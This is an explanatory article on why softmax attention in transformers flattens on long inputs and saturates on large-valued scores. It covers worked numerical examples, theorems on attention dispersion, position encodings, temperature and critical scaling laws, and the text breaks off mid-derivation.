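# Why softmax attention fails on longer and larger-valued inputs than it was trained on

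## How softmax attention weights respond to score size and sequence length

Attention is how a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, combines information from different parts of its input. For each part, the network computes a score for every other part it may draw on, and the softmax function converts those scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of those parts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system that relied on attention alone instead of reading the input step by step, as earlier designs did.

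Two properties of softmax matter when a transformer receives inputs unlike its training data. As the input gets longer, the attention weights shrink and become more equal. This flattening is also called dispersion or attention fading. As the scores going into softmax get larger, nearly all the weight moves to a single token. This concentration is also called saturation. Both effects follow from the softmax formula, and small examples can show them.

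### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. It represents each token by a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). Each layer contains an attention step, where tokens exchange information, and a feedforward step, which transforms each token's vector separately.

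In attention, learned matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token the layer is updating, the keys represent the tokens it may draw on, and the values hold the content it averages. Each set of these matrices forms a head. The 2017 transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, with 64 numbers in every query and key. In a text-generating model, each head compares a token's query only with the keys of that token and the ones before it, so the number of keys grows as the text gets longer.

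A normalisation layer (usually LayerNorm or RMSNorm) rescales each token's vector to a standard size, and most current transformers have one just before every attention step. A positional encoding adds information about a token's position, which the attention formula lacks. Absolute encodings give each position its own vector, while relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens.

Many of the experiments on larger inputs use in-context learning. A later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as learning from the prompt with no gradient-based change to the model's parameters. A typical prompt lists several inputs to an unknown function with their outputs, then gives one more input whose output the model has to predict.

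### From scores to weights

A score is the number that a query and a key produce before softmax: their dot product divided by a constant, normally √d, where d is the length of the key vector. Papers often call it a logit. Write z₁, …, zₙ for the scores that one query gets from n keys. The attention weight of token k is then

aₖ = exp(zₖ/θ) / (exp(z₁/θ) + … + exp(zₙ/θ))

where θ is the temperature, a positive number that is 1 unless someone sets it otherwise. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of one query sum to 1.

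At temperature 1, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the scores and flattens the weights to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Lowering it to one third triples the scores and sharpens the weights to 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the two limits. As the temperature falls to zero, softmax puts all the weight on the largest score, and as it rises without bound, every token gets an equal weight. At every temperature between these limits, a higher score gets a larger weight, so sharpening the weights helps only when the head already gives the right token the highest score.

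The √d in the score is a fixed temperature. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 components, a typical dot product would be around 8 in size, and they suspected that such scores push softmax into regions with extremely small gradients. At temperature 1, the derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a). This is 0.22 for the leading token above, but it falls to 0.0001 if the weight rises to 0.9999, which leaves almost no gradient for training. Dividing by √d brings the typical score back to about 1, but it corrects only for the number of components. Larger inputs can also produce large dot products, and *Alternatives to the Scaled Dot Product for Attention in the Transformer* (2023) notes that dimension is not their only cause.

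Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The scores (102, 101, 100) therefore give the same weights as (2, 1, 0). *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) lists this property for both softmax and sparsemax, an alternative that can assign weights of exactly zero. The ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so a score that is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that is higher by 5 gets about 148 times. A large input therefore has no effect on the weights if it raises every score by the same amount, but it can change them if it multiplies every score, because that also multiplies the differences.

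### What happens as tokens are added

Suppose one token leads all the others by 5, and the others tie. Its weight is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e⁻⁵)

When one token scores 5 higher than all the others, which are tied, its softmax weight is about 0.91 in a sequence of 16 tokens, 0.13 with 1,024 tokens, and 0.009 with 16,384. The weight drops below one half at about 150 tokens. The top token still gets 148 times the weight of any other token, but in the longest sequence the other 16,383 tokens together take 99% of the total.

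Softmax attention weights always sum to one, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that more positions share this total as the sequence grows. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the fixed total also prevents a head from lowering all its weights at once, even when no token is very relevant, so irrelevant tokens always receive some weight. Each receives very little, but these small weights can add up over a long sequence.

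A lead of 5 is realistic for a trained model. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports the difference between the largest and smallest score in each attention head when two of Google's open language models processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average difference was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, and across the heads of Gemma 2B it ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. The top score's lead over the runner-up cannot exceed this difference, so a lead of 5 over every other token is on the high side for an average head. The paper also proves that attention weights must flatten once the input is long enough, provided the scores stay within fixed bounds.

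### What happens as scores grow

If every key in the earlier example with scores (2, 1, 0) becomes three times as large while the query stays the same, the dot products also triple. The scores become (6, 3, 0), and the weights go from (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) to (0.95, 0.05, 0.002), just as they would if the temperature were divided by three. If the query triples as well, the scores become (18, 9, 0), nine times their original values. The first token then gets nearly all the weight, 0.9999, while the second gets 0.0001 and the third about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Only tokens with exactly equal scores keep the same weights relative to each other, because the difference between their scores stays zero.

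*SSA* (2025) describes how ordinary numerical data can make softmax act like a function that returns only the maximum. An input value much larger than its neighbours produces a larger vector, which widens the gaps between scores. A normalisation layer directly before attention would cancel the effect of multiplying a whole vector by three, so the proofs about large inputs depend on what normalisation leaves unchanged.

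Flattening and concentration harm different tasks. Veličković and colleagues call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many there are. Finding the largest number in a list is sharp. A head that does this must keep most of its weight on one token, so flattening harms it but concentration on the right token does not. Averaging a list requires weight spread evenly across the tokens, so concentration harms it and flattening does not. In-context learning of an unknown function is closer to averaging, because a model has to combine several examples to work out the function, and a head with all its weight on one example can't use the others.

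### Measuring the weights

Four quantities describe these changes, two for the scores and two for the weights. The score gap, Δ, is the largest score minus the next largest. The score spread, δ, is the largest score minus the smallest. For the scores (2, 1, 0), the gap is 1 and the spread is 2.

The entropy of the attention weights is −(a₁ ln a₁ + … + aₙ ln aₙ). It is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the weights are equal. The weights (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) have an entropy of 0.83, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. Veličković and colleagues use entropy as a proxy for sharpness and prove that lowering the temperature always lowers the entropy.

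The effective context size of a query with attention weights a₁, …, aₙ is 1/(a₁² + … + aₙ²), which is roughly the number of tokens the query uses. It is n when the weights are equal and 1 when all the weight is on one token. In the example, the squared weights are 0.44, 0.06 and 0.01, which gives an effective context size of 1.96, so the query uses about two of the three tokens.

| Scores | Tokens | Score gap | Score spread | Leading weight | Entropy | Effective context size |
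|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.96 |
| (6, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| (18, 9, 0) | 3 | 9 | 18 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| One leads by 5 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| One leads by 5 | 1,024 | 5 | 5 | 0.13 | 6.43 | 60 |
| One leads by 5 | 16,384 | 5 | 5 | 0.009 | 9.67 | about 7,100 |

In the last three rows, the gap and spread of the scores stay the same while the weights go from nearly one-token selection to nearly equal shares, so the scores alone would not reveal the flattening. The two measures of the weights can also disagree. At 1,024 tokens, the entropy is 6.43 out of a possible 6.93, which looks close to uniform, but the effective context size is only 60. The effective context size squares the weights, which gives the leading token's 13% far more influence than the logarithm in the entropy does. So a claim that attention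 has flattened depends somewhat on the measure used.

The gap and the spread also put limits on the leading weight. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that when every other score lies at least Δ below the largest, the leading weight is at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^−Δ)

which is the formula of the length example with Δ in place of 5. Putting the spread δ where Δ stands gives a ceiling, because no rival can lie further below the leader than δ. For (2, 1, 0) the floor is 0.58 and the ceiling 0.79, with the true value of 0.67 between them. The ceiling is informative for Gemma 2B. At 4,000 tokens, a head with the average spread of 5.69 can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token, whereas the head with a spread of 14.78 could still put more than 99% there. An average over heads hides this.

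The leading token's weight depends on length and scale through the product (n − 1)e^−Δ, which grows with the number of tokens and shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. In the earlier example, the leader's weight had fallen to 0.009 among 16,384 tokens. Tripling all the scores widens its lead from 5 to 15 and raises its weight to 0.995. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds both outcomes in one mathematical model, where the sharpness of attention increases with context length. Attention collapses onto the single nearest token if sharpness increases too quickly, and averages over an ever larger number of tokens if it increases too slowly. *SharpDraft* (2026), which tries to keep a text-generation speed-up working over long outputs, likewise treats the number of keys and the contrast between their scores as separate causes of a change in attention.

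Softmax concentrates weight more easily when one token has a clear lead. When many tokens nearly tie for the highest score, they split the weight, and Horbatko (2026) notes in *Sessa* that each one's share falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of competitors. Widening the gap between the tied tokens and the rest shifts weight to the tied group, but each tied token can get at most an equal share of the total, which is a tenth when ten tokens tie.

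### Which failures softmax explains

Length generalisation means performing a task on sequences longer than any seen in training. Scale shift means that test inputs or targets have numerical values outside the training range. Transformers can fail badly at length generalisation and under scale shift. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to pick out the largest item from sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16 and 12.4% of the time on sets of 16,384. The transformers of Naim and colleagues learned straight-line functions from examples almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.000009, but the error was 27 when the test functions had coefficients from a range ten times wider.

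The arithmetic above predicts that attention weights change in situations like these, but it doesn't show that the change causes the errors. Longer sequences contain positions and distances absent from training, which could also cause errors. Jurafsky and Martin warn that absolute position vectors near the maximum length may get little training and generalise poorly. In one experiment, softmax helped at greater length. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained a one-head model to retrieve the token a fixed distance back, once with softmax and once with raw scores divided by the sequence length. The version without softmax fitted the distances in its training data but made errors at new ones, because training had never constrained its scores there.

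It is similarly uncertain whether concentration causes the failure. Naim and colleagues found that the effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8 as the query value moved away from the training range, which is consistent with softmax acting like a maximum. They then raised the temperature to spread the weights out again, first in a trained model and later throughout training, but neither change recovered accuracy. They also trace part of the failure to the final normalisation layer, which caps the model's output whatever attention does.

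Flattening or concentration of the attention weights may cause all or part of an observed failure, or merely occur alongside it. Proofs show what softmax must do under stated assumptions, and experiments on small models trained from scratch test whether accuracy falls when the weights change. Measurements inside pretrained language models show whether the same changes occur there, and experiments that rescale the scores or replace softmax show how much accuracy recovers.

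## Proofs that attention flattens as sequences grow

As a sequence grows, a softmax head that attends to all of it can stay focused on one token only if that token's score lead over the others also grows. In a transformer with standard layers, this lead has an upper bound that doesn't depend on sequence length. The proofs that attention must flatten all use this bound. Some workarounds remove the bound, while others limit how many tokens a head can attend to or replace ordinary softmax.

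### Changing one symbol of a long input

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that changing one symbol in an input of length n changes a transformer's vector at the last position, which the model uses to make its prediction, by at most a constant divided by n, written O(1/n). Doubling the input length therefore halves this bound.

The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose all scores lie between −A and A. The altered token's exponential is then at most e^A, and each of the other n − 1 exponentials is at least e^−A, so the altered token gets a weight of at most e^(2A)/(n − 1). This bound holds before and after the change, so each average moves by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The feedforward step can enlarge this movement only by a fixed factor because it is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that a change in its input causes at most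 a proportional change in its output. In the next layer every token's vector is slightly different, but an average of changes of size 1/n is also of size 1/n. With a fixed number of layers, the factors multiply to a constant, so the total change is still at most proportional to 1/n.

That constant is very large. Each layer multiplies it by H·C², where H is the number of heads, C = 2(1 + e^(2A) + K), and K is the largest factor by which the feedforward step can enlarge a change. With one head, K = 1 and scores that span a range of 2A = 5.7, C is about 600, and two layers give a constant of about 130 billion. The limit is then smaller than the original change in the symbol only for inputs longer than about 130 billion symbols. Hahn described the results as asymptotic and cautioned that they need not be conclusive evidence about practical systems.

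### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit of a string of length n changes its parity, but changes a transformer's output by only O(1/n). Hahn considered the task of predicting the next symbol in random strings that can end only after an even number of ones. As the strings get longer, a transformer's loss approaches that of a model that knows only how often each symbol occurs. A recurrent network doesn't have this problem because it reads one symbol at a time, so it can store the current parity and flip it at every 1.

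The lemma limits a model's confidence, but a model can be right with almost no confidence. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the parameters of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it recognises parity at every length, and their implementation made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. The first layer averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of ones. The feedforward step marks the position whose number is k, and the second layer checks whether that position is odd or even. The sign of the final number gives the answer, and for even n the number's absolute value is 2·tanh(c)/n², where c is a positive constant that sets the attention scores. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, the model gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5000004.

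Chiang and Cholak also restored the confidence with LayerNorm, which divides a vector by its standard deviation and so can stretch a tiny difference back to a fixed size. This stretching violates the Lipschitz assumption. The confidence is fully restored only without the small constant that implementations add to the divisor for numerical stability. With that constant, the loss is lower than without LayerNorm but still rises with length.

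A transformer's failure on parity is weak evidence that its attention flattened, because parity is hard for reasons unrelated to flattening. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proved that no one-layer transformer can compute parity, however large its attention scores are. The proof uses average sensitivity, the number of positions where flipping the bit changes the output, averaged over all strings of length n. Parity has average sensitivity n, but the average sensitivity of any function that a one-layer transformer computes grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Parity is also hard to learn. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) showed that, on long inputs, a small change to the parameters of a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function usually makes it compute a different function.

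### Limits on every attention weight

Veličković and colleagues proved a result about the weights themselves. Their Lemma 2.1 assumes only that every score lies between two constants, m and M, at every length. Write δ for M − m, the largest spread that the scores can have. A token's weight is greatest when its own score is M and all the others are m. Its exponential is then exp(M/θ), and the sum of all n exponentials is at least n·exp(m/θ), so

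aₖ ≤ exp(M/θ) / (n·exp(m/θ)) = exp(δ/θ)/n

Swapping m and M gives the lower limit:

aₖ ≥ exp(−δ/θ)/n

Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With a spread of 5.69 and a temperature of 1, exp(δ) is about 296, so each weight in a sequence of 4,000 tokens lies between 0.0000008 and 0.074. In a sequence of 400,000 tokens, both limits are a hundred times smaller.

### Why the scores stay within limits

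Theorem 2.2 shows that a transformer with a finite vocabulary meets the lemma's condition. The input vectors come from a finite list, so they lie in a bounded region whatever the sequence length. A feedforward step applies one continuous function to each vector, and a continuous function maps a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region. An attention step outputs a weighted average with positive weights that sum to 1, so its output stays within the convex hull of the value vectors, however many there are. Repeating the argument through the layers bounds every query and key, and therefore every score, by limits that depend on the trained parameters and not on n.

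The lemma then applies to every head that attends to the whole sequence. For any small ε, all of the head's weights are below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/θ)/ε. With a spread of 5.69, no token can have more than 1% of the weight once the sequence is longer than about 29,600 tokens.

Proposition 3.1 gives a formula for the ceiling on the spread:

δ ≤ 2 · σ_Q · σ_K · ‖y‖ · max‖xᵢ‖

Here y is the vector the head turns into a query, the xᵢ are the vectors it turns into keys, and σ_Q and σ_K are the largest factors by which the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. The formula holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. A normalisation layer just before attention limits ‖y‖ and ‖xᵢ‖, so only the matrices can widen the spread, and they are fixed after training. In the one-head model that Veličković and colleagues trained, the spread and its ceiling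 rose together during training, even though training penalised large parameters.

They suggest two reasons why pretrained models don't learn much wider spreads between scores. Errors in the training data discourage very large parameters, and the gradient that would push low scores further down may vanish once the weights are already sharp.

### Inputs without limits and layers with jumps

The proof doesn't require a finite vocabulary. *SEMA* (2025), which extends the theorem to attention that replaces the exponential with other functions, notes that it is enough for inputs to be bounded in magnitude, and that the theorem may fail if they aren't. This matters for numerical data, which has no fixed vocabulary. But Lian (2026) points out in *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* that normalising each vector before attention keeps queries and keys bounded at any sequence length.

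The proofs also need limits on position vectors, because these are part of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at every length. It has no normalisation layer, and the entries of its position vectors grow as a power of the position number. One of its heads must find the position whose number equals the number of ones. That position's score exceeds every other by a margin that grows at least in proportion to n⁶, where n is the sequence length, so softmax stays sharp at any length. But this requires scores far larger than those of real models. At a length of 1,000, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, while the widest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B is 32.74.

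Attention weights still flatten when LayerNorm lacks its stabilising constant. LayerNorm is then discontinuous, but its output is still bounded, so the attention scores are bounded too. The discontinuity does let a later layer stretch a difference of order 1/n back to full size, so flattened weights don't guarantee a wrong answer in exact arithmetic.

Veličković and colleagues use rounding to show that flattening must eventually cause errors. Suppose a one-head model must find the largest item in a list with one large item and n − 1 copies of a smaller one. Once the weight on the large item is too small for the computer's number format to register, the head's output is the same as for a list of small items only, so the model gives both lists the same answer and is wrong on at least one. With a spread of 5.69, this is certain beyond about 38,000 tokens in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that registers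 relative differences down to 1/128, and beyond about 2.5 billion tokens in 32-bit arithmetic. Errors can start much earlier, because a classifier may misclassify the averaged output before rounding erases the difference.

### Position encodings and limited windows

The theorem covers heads that attend to the whole sequence. A head that attends to only the latest 500 tokens never has more than 500 weights, so its attention stops flattening once the sequence reaches that length. Veličković and colleagues add that even a short window can be out of distribution for a head if its training included no problems that large.

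Rotary position encoding (RoPE), common in current language models, doesn't provide such a window. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length, so the dot product still can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the ceiling from Proposition 3.1 holds at every distance. If the scores lie between −B and B, no weight in a sequence of n tokens exceeds e^(2B)/n, by Lemma 2.1 with a spread of 2B. In *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?*, Godavarti (2026) studied rotations that depend on the tokens between query and key. These suppress distant tokens well at moderate lengths, but he proved that no choice of rotations can preserve the signal from nearby tokens indefinitely as the number of distant ones grows.

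ALiBi, another position method, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. The lowest scores then fall without limit as the sequence grows, so no constant m exists and the proof fails at its first step. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per position and the tokens otherwise tie. A token d positions back then adds e^(−0.1d) to the softmax sum, which stays below 10.51 at any sequence length. The nearest token therefore keeps at least 9.5% of the weight, and all tokens more than 100 positions back together get at most about 0.004%.

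A distance penalty that grows without limit doesn't always prevent flattening. Lian analysed penalties of c·log(1 + d), which give a token d positions back a weight in proportion to (1 + d)^−c. Attention keeps a fixed share on recent tokens if c is above 1, and flattens if c is 1 or less. At c = 1 the flattening is very slow. If all tokens would otherwise score equally, the nearest 512 still hold about 55% of the weight in a sequence of 131,072, compared with 0.4% without a penalty.

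These differences show up at practical lengths. Lian trained language models with 25 million parameters on sequences of 512 tokens and tested them on sequences 16 times longer. In models with position encodings that force attention to flatten, including RoPE, 63% to 90% of the attention went to tokens more than 512 positions back. In models with ALiBi and similar methods, the share was 1% to 2%.

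ALiBi achieves this by effectively ignoring distant tokens. With a penalty of 0.1 per position, a relevant token 10,000 positions back has 1,000 subtracted from its score, more than any realistic score can offset. Such a head can't find the largest number in a long list unless that number is near the end. Lian notes that the study's measure, prediction loss on long text, rewards a model for not being disturbed by distant context rather than for using it.

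### Temperature

The upper limit on the weights contains exp(δ/θ), which grows without bound as the temperature θ falls to zero. At zero, the head puts all its weight on the top-scoring token (hard attention), so the weights don't flatten. But Hahn proved that hard-attention transformers can't recognise parity. Fixing a small fraction of the symbols can determine where the heads attend, so that the output depends on only a few of the remaining symbols, however many there are.

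Veličković and colleagues report that training large transformers with hard attention tends to work badly. Switching to zero temperature after training is also risky, because the wrong token may have the highest score on long inputs. Their proposed fix, adaptive temperature, lowers the temperature θ when the attention weights are spread out but keeps it above zero, so the theorem still applies.

The proof also depends on softmax giving every token a positive weight. α-entmax, a family of functions that includes sparsemax, can give tokens a weight of zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that α-entmax can keep a constant weight on a fixed number of top tokens at any length, provided their scores exceed those of the other tokens by more than a threshold that doesn't depend on n.

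### Sharp functions and averages

Flattening is a problem for sharp functions such as the maximum, which depend on a fixed number of inputs. Chiang and Cholak give a simpler example, deciding whether a string begins with a 1. In their hand-built solution, the first symbol's attention score before softmax exceeds all others by a constant c, and the model's confidence depends directly on that symbol's attention weight. With c = 5, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.61 for 16 tokens to 0.52 for 1,024.

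Unlike parity, which depends on every input, sharp functions depend on only a few. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that a function of k inputs has an average sensitivity of at most k, so a theory based on sensitivity doesn't class sharp functions as hard. The flattening theorem, however, predicts trouble on long inputs for exactly these functions.

Flattening doesn't stop attention from computing averages, because averages need even weights and equal scores produce them at any length. The majority function, for example, is true when more than half the bits are ones. Kozachinskiy and colleagues compute it with one head that averages the bits and compares the result with one half. When the ones and zeros are nearly tied, the average of n bits differs from one half by only about 1/n, so the model's confidence still shrinks with length, but flattening isn't the cause.

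A head can also stay selective if the number of relevant tokens grows in proportion to the sequence length. If 1% of the tokens are relevant and each scores 5 higher than the rest before the softmax, together they get about 60% of the weight at every length. If the number of relevant tokens is fixed instead, the same lead gives them a combined weight that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows.

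### The length at which the theorem takes effect

Theorem 2.2 guarantees that attention eventually flattens. Its upper limit on any token's weight, exp(δ)/n, is uninformative until n exceeds exp(δ), because before then it is above 1. At that length, a token can still have about half the weight if its score exceeds every other token's by the full spread δ. The table uses the spreads that Veličković and colleagues measured in the Gemma models on one code file, and its last two columns give the more exact limit on any token's weight, 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^−δ).

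| Head | Score spread | exp(δ), in tokens | Highest possible weight, 4,000 tokens | Highest possible weight, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, narrowest | 2.28 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Gemma 2B, average | 5.69 | 300 | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| Gemma 2B, widest | 14.78 | 2.6 million | 0.998 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 7B, narrowest | 0.09 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| Gemma 7B, average | 5.82 | 340 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
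| Gemma 7B, widest | 32.74 | 170 trillion | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

The theorem matters within a few hundred tokens for an average head, but it has no practical effect on the widest head in Gemma 7B. A model may need only a few sharp heads for a given task, so the average is weak evidence of whether the model will fail at it.

The thresholds are estimates and could be too low or too high. The theorem's δ is the widest spread that any input could produce, but the estimates use the spread from one code file. Another text could produce a wider spread, which would raise the threshold. But the ceiling assumes that every other token has the lowest score in the head. In practice most score higher, so the leading token loses its weight sooner than the table indicates.

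The theorem also doesn't determine which layer flattens first. Residual connections add each token's old vector to its new one. Without them, if every token attends to the whole sequence, a fully flattened layer gives all tokens the same vector, so every later layer has equal scores and can only average. Residual connections keep the tokens distinct, and Veličković and colleagues note that the query and key matrices of a later layer can then widen the spread of scores again.

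## How fast scores must grow to keep attention selective

The weight formula shows how much wider the top token's lead must become as an input grows. For a token that leads n − 1 equal competitors by Δ, solving w = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^−Δ) for the gap gives

Δ = ln((n − 1) · w/(1 − w))

| Tokens | Gap for a weight of 0.1 | Gap for a weight of 0.5 | Gap for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
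| 1,024 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 131,072 | 9.6 | 11.8 | 14.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 11.7 | 13.9 | 16.1 |

Each doubling of the input length adds about 0.69 (ln 2) to the required gap, whatever the target weight. The gap therefore grows slowly with length, and for a weight of 0.9, an input of a million tokens needs a gap only 3.3 times as wide as an input of 16 tokens does. But the scores in trained heads often don't spread widely enough to provide it. With the average score spread in Gemma 2B, 5.69, a token can hold a weight of 0.9 against at most about 33 competitors. The widest spread, 14.78, raises that limit to about 290,000. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, call this softmax crowding and count it among the reasons language models use less context than they nominally accept.

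The simplest way to widen the gap is to multiply every score by a number β, which is the same as dividing the temperature by β. If a token leads the others by 5, giving it a weight of 0.9 requires a β of 1.8 at 1,024 tokens and 3.2 at a million. The larger β would be harmful on a short input. At 16 tokens, it increases the lead to 16 and leaves the other 15 tokens with a combined weight of about 0.000002, so the head can no longer combine information from several tokens.

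If the lead is fixed and the competitors are equal, the multiplier must grow in proportion to log n. Real competitors may be unequal, and a longer input may contain stronger ones. Theorists have derived several growth laws from different assumptions about the competitors.

### Equally similar tokens

*Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which all pairs of distinct tokens are equally similar. Each token's vector, rescaled to length 1, serves as its query, key and value. A token's score is 1 with itself and ρ with any other token, where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The vectors form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. The model multiplies all scores by β = γ ln n, where γ is a constant.

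Each token therefore scores highest with itself, by a gap of γ(1 − ρ) ln n. For it to give itself a weight of one half, the gap must be about ln n, so the critical value is γ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 when ρ = 0.5.

| γ (with ρ = 0.5) | Multiplier at 1,024 tokens | Weight on own token, 1,024 tokens | Weight on own token, 1,048,576 tokens | Similarity of two tokens after one layer, as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
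| 1 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 13.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity, which starts at 0.5 and equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Below the critical value, every token's output approaches the same average of the whole input, so the tokens merge into one direction, which is called rank collapse. Above the critical value, the layer returns each token's vector unchanged. At the critical value, each token keeps half its weight on itself and spreads the other half over the rest, which pulls the tokens closer without merging them.

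A residual connection reduces the merging but doesn't prevent it. If the layer adds back the old vector, also of length 1, the similarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when γ is below its critical value and to 0.64 when γ equals it. The critical value also rises as the tokens become more alike. Without a residual connection, one layer at the critical γ raises the similarity to 0.8. The critical γ is then 5, so a second layer with γ = 2 merges the tokens.

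Training also suffers. Below the critical value, the gradient that flows back through the attention step (without the residual connection) vanishes as n grows. At the critical value, its mean square is a quarter of what it is above that value.

An exact simplex needs at least as many dimensions as tokens, which no long-context model has. Chen and colleagues therefore also let the similarities vary between two limits, ρ₁ and ρ₂. Tokens move closer together when γ is below 1/(1 − ρ₁), and the layer copies its input when γ is above 1/(1 − ρ₂). Between these values there can be a useful range where attention settles on a small group of related tokens.

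Suppose an input has 1,048,576 tokens, and a given token has a similarity of 0.8 to 1,024 of them and 0 to the rest. With γ = 0.5, the related group gets 20% of the weight and the unrelated tokens get nearly all the remainder. With γ = 1, the group gets 97%. With γ = 3, the group's share falls back to 20% because the token puts 80% on itself. A head can therefore give the group too little weight if its multiplier is either too small or too large.

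The evidence for this model consists of proofs and simulations. Chen and colleagues passed random vectors through a single attention layer and found a sharp change near γ = 1/(1 − ρ) in high dimensions and a gradual one in low dimensions. They did not test trained models.

### Random keys on a sphere

In the simplex, the gap between the highest score and the next highest stays the same as tokens are added. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* drops this assumption. Its model has one fixed query, a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and n keys scattered at random over the same sphere. As the input gets longer, the nearest keys lie closer to the query and their scores lie closer together. The multiplier has to compensate for these narrower gaps as well as for the larger number of keys.

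A counting argument gives the critical multiplier:

1. A key's score falls short of a perfect match by half its squared distance from the query. Call this shortfall T.
2. With multiplier β, the key's weight is proportional to e^(−βT), so only keys with T up to about 1/β matter much. These lie within a distance of about 1/√β.
3. The surface of the sphere has d − 1 dimensions, so the expected number of keys that close is proportional to n · β^(−(d−1)/2).
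4. This number stays near 1 when β grows like n^(2/(d−1)).

How fast scores must grow depends strongly on the dimension d. Up to a constant factor, they must grow as √n for d = 5, which is 1,000 at a million tokens, and as n^(1/16) for d = 33, which is about 2.4. In five dimensions, a million random points crowd closely around any query, but in 33 dimensions even the nearest point is still some way off, so its lead over the others hardly shrinks as more points are added.

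If the multiplier grows faster than the critical rate, attention collapses onto the nearest key. At exactly that rate, a few of the nearest keys keep sizeable weights, which vary randomly from one input to the next. If the multiplier grows more slowly, the head averages over more and more keys, but attention doesn't become uniform over the input, and those keys can be a shrinking fraction of the tokens. For example, in five dimensions with a million tokens, a multiplier of 100 leaves the head averaging over roughly 100 nearby keys, about one in 10,000.

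The exponent depends on the dimension of the region the keys occupy, which may be far lower than the number of entries in each key vector. If the keys lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface that passes through the query, the surface's dimension replaces d − 1. RoPE and short-range dependence between tokens change only the constant. In simulations with random keys in five dimensions, the largest weight changed from small to nearly 1 along the predicted √n line.

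### Gaussian scores

Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, study transformers at initialisation. They describe the same two dangers, rank collapse and what they call entropy collapse, in which highly concentrated attention makes training unstable. They treat the attention scores as correlated Gaussian random numbers, much like the energies in the random energy model from physics, and find that a multiplier of order √(log n) balances the two dangers.

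Chen and colleagues explain this result using the simpler case of n independent scores with mean 0 and variance 1. The highest score is close to √(2 ln n), and the gaps between the top few scores shrink in proportion to 1/√(2 ln n). To keep those gaps constant, the multiplier must grow like √(log n).

It may seem odd that shrinking gaps call for a smaller multiplier than the constant gaps of the simplex. But the bulk of the competitors is much further behind in the Gaussian case. An average score is 0, so the leader's advantage over the bulk grows by itself as tokens arrive. After multiplication, the leader's exponential is about exp(β√(2 ln n)), while the n exponentials add up to about n · exp(β²/2) as long as β is below √(2 ln n). The ratio of the two is

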